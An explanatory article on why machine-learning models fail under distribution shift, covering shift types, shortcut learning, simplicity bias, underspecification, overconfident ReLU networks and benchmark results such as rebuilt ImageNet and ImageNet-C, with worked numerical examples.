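# Why AI models that work only under familiar conditions fail elsewhere, and how attackers exploit it

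## What does it mean for a model to work only under certain conditions?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build a model that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers collect thousands of street scenes, pay people to mark the pedestrians, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the marks. The images are the inputs, the marks are the labels, and together they are the training data.

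A model that works only under certain conditions can score very well in testing and then fail in use, because the conditions of use differ from those in which its developers gathered the examples. The difference may be accidental, such as darkness, snow, a new camera or a new hospital, or someone may create it deliberately to make the model fail. Researchers call a model robust to the extent that it stays accurate through such changes.

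### The test set and the same-distribution assumption

A model with enough internal numbers can memorise its training data, so a good score on that data is little evidence that it will work on new data. Developers therefore set aside some labelled examples before training and score the finished model on this held-out test set. Memorising the training data cannot raise that score, because the model was not trained on the test examples.

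The score is a fair guide to how the model will do on new cases of the same sort, with the same cameras, the same cities, and the same mix of hours and weather. Using it to predict performance in use assumes that the cases in use are of that sort too. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. It means that every case in training, testing and use comes separately from the same probability distribution. The training distribution is the range of cases behind the training data and how often each kind occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks.

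*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons the conditions a model relies on may not hold: biased collection of the training examples, changes in the world after training, and changes in how the data are measured or described. Its example of a changing world is a model that predicts electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and goes wrong as the climate shifts and households start using renewable energy.

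Biased collection is the harder fault to notice, because the test set usually shares the bias. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case its authors encountered, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had blood samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy comparison group. A model could distinguish the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, drinking and many other ways unrelated to the disease. A test set drawn from the same two groups would have produced the same near-perfect score, but that score would have been very little evidence of how well the test worked on the older men it was meant for.

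Using a model can also change the cases it is applied to. The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model links Oxford shoes to repayment and sneakers to default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon all of them wear Oxfords, though they are no more creditworthy than before.

### Risk, and the gap between two risks

A little notation makes it possible to say how much a model loses. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the right answer. Let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The risk of the model under the training distribution P is its average loss over all the cases that P could produce:

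R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With this loss, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Another loss might penalize a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody has all the cases. Developers estimate it with the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the cases they have.

Now let Q be the deployment distribution, the range and frequency of cases that the model meets in use. The people who rely on the model care about R_Q(f), while the test set gives an estimate of R_P(f). The difference

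R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

is the price of changing distributions, or the shift gap. (It can be negative, if the cases in use happen to be easier than those in the test.)

A test score can differ from performance in use because of two separate errors. First, a finite test set gives a slightly inaccurate estimate of R_P(f), though a larger test set reduces this error. The second error is the shift gap, which more test cases from P do not reduce. They only make the estimate of R_P(f) more precise, and R_P(f) may differ from the risk in use. Zhao points out that classical theory deals with the difference between empirical risk and risk under P. Saying anything about the shift gap requires a further assumption about how Q relates to P.

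### Three ways for a distribution to shift

A distribution over inputs and answers can change in more than one place. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts what students know, separates the possibilities by splitting the joint probability of an input and its answer in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each answer is the right one. P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the answer.

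Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. ("Covariates" are what statisticians call inputs.) For example, a developer might train a model on photographs of cats and dogs and then give it cartoons. The pictures are different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule for labeling them has not changed.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Influenza produces the same cough in January as in July, but far more of the people coughing in January have influenza. Suppose 80% of influenza patients cough and 20% of other patients do. If 5% of a clinic's patients have influenza, a patient with a cough has about a 17% chance of having it. If 40% have it, the chance is about 73%. A model trained on summer patients will therefore miss too many influenza cases in winter.

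Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. A shopper who asks for a "coke" wants one particular brand in some parts of the United States and any fizzy drink in others, so a model that learnt the word in one place will misread orders in the other.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a model of this kind tries to estimate. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight. Only new labels would reveal the change, and a model in use normally gets none.

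These names describe which part of the distribution changed, but they don't guarantee that the rest stayed the same. Calling a change covariate shift means claiming that the rule linking inputs to answers is stable, and Zhao regards naming a shift without checking that claim as the most common mistake in the area. Real changes often combine different kinds of shift. Night, for example, changes both how a street looks and how many people are walking on it.

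Papers also use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. A model trained to recognize only cats and dogs cannot correctly label a fox, because "fox" is not one of its possible answers. Tamang and colleagues count a new class like this as concept shift, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a new class to illustrate label shift.

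### A pedestrian detector by day and by night

A vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night is a standard example of covariate shift. A hypothetical detector is right in 95% of daytime scenes and 60% of night scenes. Its developers test it on a set that is 90% daytime, and it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In cars that drive half their hours at night, its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. An attacker who can choose when to confront the detector can reduce its accuracy to 60% by always choosing night.

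For comparison, let a second invented detector, B, be right in 90% of daytime scenes and 85% of night scenes.

| Source of the scenes | Share at night | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Deployment | 50% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Attacker who always chooses night | 100% | 60% | 85% |

Each column shows one detector, with the same internal numbers in every row, tested on different mixes of scenes. The test-set row gives average performance under the training distribution, the deployment row gives performance under shift, and the attacker's row gives worst-case performance over the two conditions. A developer who looks only at the test set will pick A, which is the worse choice in both of the other rows.

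A's risk is R_P(f) = 8.5% and R_Q(f) = 22.5%, so its shift gap is 14 percentage points. This is the 35-point increase in A's error rate from day to night multiplied by the 40-point increase in the share of night scenes (0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14). B's error rate is only 5 points higher at night, so the same change in the mix raises its risk by 2 points. In this simple setting, a large gap requires both a model that performs unevenly across day and night and a change in the mix. Developers can work on the unevenness, but they often can't control the mix.

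The test set contained some night scenes, so a developer who scored them separately would have seen the 60%. If it contained no snow scenes, though, the score is 91.5% whether the detector gets nine in ten snow scenes right or one in ten. Snow would then be out-of-distribution (OOD) for this detector, the term for inputs or conditions that the training distribution contained very rarely or not at all. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the term more loosely, as data collected at a different time, and possibly under different conditions, than the training data.

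The measured drop in performance from day to night can be much smaller than A's. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two real detectors trained on the daytime images of EuroCity Persons. This collection of street scenes from 31 European cities has far more labelled images from day than from night. They scored each detector by its log-average miss rate, which summarises the share of pedestrians it misses across a range of false-alarm settings. One detector's miss rate rose from 14% by day to 20% by night, and the other's rose from 15% to 19%.

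Those figures alone leave open whether night scenes are simply harder for any detector. George and colleagues also gave both detectors further training on the collection's real night images, and the night-time miss rates fell to 14% and 16%. Darkness as such therefore explains little of the loss in this dataset, and most of it went away once the training data contained enough night. (Some of the gain may come from the extra training and not from the night images in particular.)

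A miss rate for a single condition, such as night, is still an average over groups of people, and it can hide higher rates for some of them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on day and night scenes and found significantly more misses at night. The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults widened from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night. Six of the eight detectors also showed a significant bias against women at night, though by day the detectors generally showed no significant difference between the sexes.

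### From bad luck to an opponent

Zhao defines worst-case performance as the highest risk over a set of possible deployment environments, and warns that the usefulness of this measure depends on the set chosen. A set that is too wide includes environments where the labels are arbitrary and no model could succeed, while one that is too narrow may leave out the change that actually occurs.

When there is an attacker, the set contains whatever conditions the attacker can bring about. The 60% for detector A assumes an attacker who can choose the hour but not the particular night scene. An attacker who could also choose the scene would pick one from the 40% that the detector gets wrong, and would succeed every time. A worst-case figure therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the same three things, which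 they call knowledge, capabilities and goals. If the threat model lets the attacker alter the input, the result may be an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. A person creates one by wearing a coat with a pattern designed to hide its wearer from the detector, but not by waiting for dark before stepping into the road, because that doesn't alter the input.

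## Why does training produce a model that fails elsewhere?

Training lowers a model's error on the examples its developers collected. The algorithm has no access to the conditions in which the model will be used, so the model can do well there only if those conditions have something in common with the training conditions. It may fail because the training data lack a condition that it meets in use, or because a misleading feature predicts the answer better in those data than the right feature does. Even when the data contain a good feature, training may produce a model that uses a different one.

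### Missing coverage

Suppose a detector learns only from dry roads, and 30% of the scenes it meets in use have snow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how wrong such a model can be, for questions with two possible answers. With P for the training distribution and Q for the deployment distribution, as before, the limit is

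R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the risk that an ordinary test set estimates.

The second term measures how much the inputs have changed. It depends on H, the class of models from which the training algorithm picks one. Take any two models in H and count how often they give different answers, first under P and then under Q. The divergence d(P, Q) is twice the largest change in that frequency that any pair shows:

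d(P, Q) = 2 · max over g, h in H of | Pr_P[g(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_Q[g(x) ≠ h(x)] |

A change in the inputs that makes no difference to how often any two models disagree therefore adds nothing to the bound.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of risk under P and risk under Q that any single model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in H does well under both P and Q, and we cannot expect training on P alone to find a good model for Q.

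To prove the bound, let g be the best joint model, so that R_P(g) + R_Q(g) = λ. Whenever f is wrong under Q, either g is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(g) plus the rate at which f and g disagree under Q. By the definition of the divergence, this disagreement rate exceeds their rate under P by at most ½ d(P, Q). Whenever f and g disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate under P is at most R_P(f) + R_P(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

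Suppose the detector's error on dry roads is 5%, and the dry scenes in use are like those in training. A flexible class H will contain two models that agree in every dry scene and disagree in every snow scene. Their disagreement rises from 0 in training to 30% in use, the share of scenes with snow, so half the divergence is 0.30. If some model in H is wrong in only 1% of cases under each distribution, λ is at most 0.02, and the bound is 5% + 30% + 2% = 37%. In the worst case, the detector is wrong in every snow scene and its error is 0.7 × 5% + 30% = 33.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points below the bound.

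Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second model to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The better it does, the larger the divergence. (The full theorem adds a term for the error of this estimate, which shrinks as the samples grow.) Developers cannot estimate λ this way, because it includes the error under Q, which they can't measure without labeled deployment inputs, so they have to assume that λ is small.

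There is no way around the assumption. Two worlds could have the same training data and the same snow scenes, but with the right answer to every snow scene in one being the wrong answer in the other. Nothing in the data would distinguish them, so the model would give the same answers in both. Its error rates on snow in the two worlds would then add up to 100%, so it would be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The overnight swap of the words "cat" and "dog" from the previous section is an example. The inputs do not change, so the divergence is zero, but any model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%. λ is therefore 1, and the bound allows any error rate.

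The second world is absurd for pedestrians in snow, and the assumption rules it out. Ben-David and colleagues avoid assuming a specific relation between the two distributions, so their bound is relative to the best joint model and gives no absolute figure. Choosing a smaller class H also adds an assumption. If any two models in H that agree on dry roads must also largely agree in snow, the divergence is small and dry-road data constrain the answers in snow. But a smaller class may contain no model that is good at both, and then λ grows.

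### Shortcuts

Anyone looking through the training images would notice if none showed snow. A missing combination, such as cows away from grass, is harder to notice when every object and background appears somewhere in the images.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learnt to classify them by location. It could also have classified the training images by shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and testing on images with the original layout couldn't show which of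 these rules it had learnt.

Location is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues call this a "shortcut feature" and use "shortcut" for the decision rule that relies on it. They also describe a less artificial case, in which a model detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learnt to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions with little information about the patient's lungs.

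A better learning algorithm may not prevent this failure, as a calculation shows. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two clues, a true feature and a shortcut. The true feature agrees with the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. The shortcut agrees with the right answer 95% of the time in training and 5% of the time in deployment. The two answers are equally common, and the clues are independent given the right answer.

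A clue that is right with probability p shifts the log-odds of an answer by ln(p / (1 − p)). For the true feature that is ln 4 = 1.39, and for the shortcut in training it is ln 19 = 2.94. The contributions of independent clues add, so when the two conflict the shortcut wins by 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%. The best possible predictor on the training data therefore follows the shortcut every time. Out of 100 cases, the clues fall out like this:

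| | Both clues right | Only the true feature right | Only the shortcut right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| Deployment | 4 | 76 | 1 | 19 |

A model that follows the shortcut is right 95% of the time in training and 5% in deployment, while a model that follows the true feature is right 80% of the time in both. A developer who relies on the ordinary test set will see 95% against 80% and pick the first model.

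The Ben-David bound is high enough to reveal the risk in this case, but calculating it requires labels from deployment. Let H be the set of rules that each follow one clue or do the opposite of it. The true-feature rule and the shortcut rule disagree in 23% of training cases and 77% of deployment cases, so half the divergence is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. The best joint model follows the true feature, and its training and deployment errors add up to λ = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Adding the shortcut's training error of 0.05 gives a bound on its deployment error of 0.05 + 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.99. Its actual deployment error is 0.95.

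Including cases from deployment in the training data would change the outcome. If they made up a fifth of the training cases, the shortcut would agree with the answer in 77% of all training cases, less than the true feature's 80%, so the best predictor would follow the true feature. Adding more data of the original kind would not have this effect, and Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts do not disappear from real datasets merely because those datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

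*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the general claim that minimising error in a single training environment gives no reason to separate causal features from spurious ones (those whose relation to the answer varies between environments). The resulting model, it argues, will therefore use both. This is a position paper with brief proofs, and much of the claim follows from the definitions. If a feature is spurious only when its relation to the answer changes somewhere, a model that depends on it will naturally do worse somewhere. Finding out which features are spurious is harder in practice, and a single environment doesn't show which ones are.

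### Simplicity bias

In the calculation above, the shortcut wins because it predicts better. Networks also come to depend on one feature when another predicts equally well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies this as an effect of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules. Standard training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of examples.

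Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they could measure exactly how simple each feature was. They counted the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from a feature, so fewer pieces meant a simpler feature. A linear feature needs only one piece, because positive examples lie on one side of a point and negative examples on the other. In a "five-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

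Shah and colleagues built one dataset with 50 features, one linear and 49 more complex ("five-slab"), any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled features among the examples so that those features no longer carried information about the answer. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the simple feature was removed before training, networks learnt the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so neither network size nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning those features.

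They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many noise features. The linear and slab features each predict the answer perfectly. After training, the network's weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times larger than those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

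A likely reason is gradient starvation. The remaining errors drive each step of training, so once a simple feature has removed most of them, little is left to push the network to learn other features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this idea to explain why networks trained on images in which texture matters learnt from a few low-frequency components (gradual changes across the picture), although the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the answer better.

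Shah and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy in a controlled setting. They combined a noisy linear feature, which could give at most 95% accuracy, with seven-slab features that could each give 100%. The networks scored about 94% to 95% on the test set, and shuffling the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Tuning SGD's settings did not help. So a bias towards simple rules, which people often credit for neural networks' success on new data, lowered these networks' accuracy by five percentage points even without any shift in the data.

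Shah and colleagues found a similar result with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of each photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Randomly replacing the photographs didn't affect the four networks' accuracy, but randomly replacing the digits would have ruined it.

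It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the misleading features in real data are simple. Some may not look simple to a person, since Geirhos and colleagues mention shortcuts made of high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. The evidence comes from stacked digits and similar constructions because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, there was no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", so researchers used datasets whose features they could specify. The paper defines the term, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

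Simplicity bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) attributes gaps in accuracy between groups to this bias even when the groups were equally common in the training data. One group being harder for the model to learn was enough to produce a gap.

### Underspecification

Two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so simplicity bias does not fully determine how a model fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with about the same test score. Because the procedure selects only for that score, small arbitrary choices determine which of these models the developer gets.

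A textbook model of an epidemic provides a simple illustration. In the model, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early counts equally well. The first pair leads to a peak with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 58%. A fitting program will return one pair or the other depending on where it starts. Epidemiologists address this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

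For a network with millions of internal numbers, such outside knowledge is usually unavailable. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting values. They tested all 50 on the ordinary test images and on the same images with corruptions added at the strongest setting.

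| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 networks scored nearly the same on ordinary images, but the spread in their scores was more than twenty times as wide on pixelated images. A network's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. On average, a pair of these networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

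The same figures limit what underspecification can explain. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, and a network two standard deviations above the average would have regained only about 5 of them. All 50 networks did badly on pixelated images, and how badly each did depended on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed produces only some of the models that would score equally well. A robust model may exist that none of the 50 runs came near, but the experiment does not show that one does.

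D'Amour and colleagues' work on language gives clearer evidence that chance can decide which shortcut a model uses. They trained five copies of BERT, a language model, then further trained each copy 20 separate times, with different random seeds, to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers then took sentences about "a doctor", or someone in another profession, and compared how similar each model rated them to the same sentences about a woman and about a man. The cor­relation between this difference in ratings and the real share of women in the profession was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. All the models had the same architecture and training data, and their test scores did not reveal this variation.

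### High confidence far from the training data

A model that gives arbitrary answers in unfamiliar conditions would do less damage if its confidence also dropped, because the system around it could then slow down or request help. In many networks confidence does not drop, and for one common type the reason is mathematical.

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest is the model's confidence. These numbers depend only on the gaps between scores. With two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

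Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, examined networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. From some point on, the scaled input αx stays in a single region for good. The score for answer k there is

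f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. As α grows, the gap between the best score and the rest grows in proportion, and the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input. The only condition is that no two answers have identical v_k in any region, which they expect of practically any normally trained network. Nothing in the argument depends on the answer being right, or on the input resembling anything in the training data.

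Some classifiers do become less certain as an input moves away from the training examples. Hein and colleagues showed this for radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance between the input and those examples. With K possible answers, the networks' confidence falls towards 1/K.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up without limit. Scaling up an image of a dry street also wouldn't produce an image of a snowy one. The theorem shows that a ReLU network has no built-in tendency to become less certain far from its training data, but not that the network is certain about every unfamiliar image.

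Shortcuts also lead to misplaced confidence, even on inputs that aren't far from the training data. In the example of the two clues, the best predictor is most confident when the clues agree. The log-odds are then 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33, a confidence of 98.7%. This is accurate in training, where agreeing clues are right in 76 cases out of 77. In deployment, the clues agree in 23 cases out of 100 and are both wrong in 19 of those 23, but the predictor is still 98.7% confident. A network with an extreme simplicity bias would do worse, since it would stay confident in its one simple feature even when all the others contradicted it.

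The reliability of a model's confidence can also depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, which differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. The relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical in the two models for the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different for a fifth type that was new to both. A hospital that checked one model's confidence on the familiar cameras would therefore have learnt little about either model's confidence on the new one.

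### Is the main cause the data or the learning method?

Researchers disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most, and the answer affects what developers should do. Developers need to collect different data if the data cause the failures, but if the learning method is the cause, they may be able to get a more robust model from the data they have.

D'Amour and colleagues draw the distinction in a way that can be tested, at least in principle. A failure is structural when a model that relies only on the proper features cannot get the best score on the training distribution, so training is bound to favour a misleading feature. A failure is underspecified when a sound model would score just as well but training returns a different one. To tell the two apart, one needs to know how well a sound model would have scored on the ordinary test. In the example with two clues, a sound model would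 score 80% against the trained model's 95%, so the failure is structural. With Shah and colleagues' linear and five-slab features, both models would score 100%, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a real example of structural failure from medicine, a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The doctor who made the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the test, and no improvement in the learning method would have changed that. The night-time pedestrian detectors from the previous section also suggest that the problem lay in the data, since further training on night images removed most of the loss in performance without any change to the detectors' design.

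*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes a more theoretical argument for this side. It contrasts a model of how often an answer accompanies an input with a model of what would happen if someone intervened to change the input. It argues that observational data alone cannot distinguish the two, and that the usual loss for training language models favours neither. On that view, a better optimiser would be no more likely to find the second model.

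The evidence against the learning method comes from experiments in which a good feature was available and the network did not use it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the network relied on a noisy linear feature even though better features would have raised its score on the training distribution itself, which makes this result the hardest to blame on the data. The stars and moons experiment also points to the learning method. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used location as its shortcut, so training it on the same images would not have produced the failure. They also observe that the most common loss function for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

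Researchers who blame the training method disagree about which part of it is responsible. They usually blame gradient descent or the architecture. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work that challenges this view, having found a bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights, before any training. That work traces the bias to activation functions such as ReLU. If it is right, replacing SGD with another algorithm would leave much of the bias in place. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* cites a 2025 theoretical analysis by Bombari and Mondelli, which found that simplicity bias in high-dimensional regression interacts in non-trivial ways with regularisation, the family of techniques that penalise complicated models.

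Theory from 2026 suggests that the two disputed causes work together. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the answer depends on whether two inputs are the same or different. Neither input is useful alone, so the network has to learn the combination. Earlier theory established how many examples are enough for this, but the paper proves that the same number is not enough when the data also contain a simple linear feature correlated with the answer. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where networks learnt the complex features only after the simple one was gone. The shortcut is in the data, but it does harm because of the order in which SGD learns features.

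Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of data is the deciding factor. They treat learning as compression, where a learner has to describe both a rule and the cases it gets wrong in as few total bits as possible. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe but may leave fewer errors to correct.

Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. A complex feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time, so it needs only about 0.08 bits per example. The complex feature takes 900 more bits to describe but saves roughly 0.21 bits on every example, so it gives the shorter total description only when there are more than about 4,400 examples. Kasetty and colleagues report that, on a partly synthetic benchmark,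 networks moved from one kind of feature to the other along the same path as an ideal compressor.

On this account, Shah and colleagues' networks may have had too few examples for the better features to give them an advantage, although they had enough to learn those features in isolation. Their experiments don't settle whether this is right. Kasetty and colleagues also predict cases in which less data is safer, because a small dataset keeps the model from picking up complex cues that are unreliable.

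With the two clues, the theory predicts that a learner will use the shortcut. The true feature is 80% accurate, so correcting its errors takes about 0.72 bits per example, compared with 0.29 for the shortcut. Every additional training example increases the shortcut's advantage, so a learner that compressed perfectly would still be wrong 95% of the time in deployment.

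## How much performance is lost, and do larger models and broader data prevent it?

The model in the two-clue example loses 90 percentage points, but only because the example reverses the shortcut. On real images, researchers have measured losses from about 3 points to more than 60, depending on how the test differs from the training data and how they calculate the loss. Larger models trained on more varied data usually do better under new conditions than smaller ones. It is harder to tell whether they can handle conditions absent from their training data or whether that data just includes more of the test conditions.

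### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

ImageNet was the main test of image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. They tried to change only the individual images. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels under the original instructions. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images.

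Every model did worse on the new test images. On ImageNet, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that started the field's rapid progress in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Losses ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and from 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues estimate that the ImageNet loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

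Three things could have caused the drop. Write P for the distribution behind the old test set, Q for the one behind the new set, and E_old and E_new for a model's error rates on the two sets. Then

E_new − E_old = (E_new − R_Q) + (R_Q − R_P) + (R_P − E_old)

E_new − R_Q is sampling error, about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images. R_Q − R_P is the shift gap. R_P − E_old is the amount by which the old test set understated the model's error. This amount could have been large because researchers had spent years adjusting their models to score well on the same images.

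Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, although they came after more rounds of adjustment and should have lost more if that overuse were to blame. A model's accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a distribution shift between the old and new images, which they had tried to avoid creating.

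Their explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy almost exactly matched the original results. But the new images may be harder only for models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that people do about equally well on the old and rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, even though the change in image selection lowered models' accuracy by several percentage points.

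### Corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C. This benchmark applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. The corrupted images on which D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks did so badly came from this benchmark.

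Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average the error rates. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

corruption error = (sum of the network's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so its advantage over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images.

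A network can have a lower mCE than another and still lose as much accuracy when images deteriorate. Suppose an old network's error rate rises from 40% on clean images to 80% on corrupted ones, and a new network's rises from 20% to 60%. The new network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, even though both networks lost 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure, they found negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption raised their error rates by about as much.

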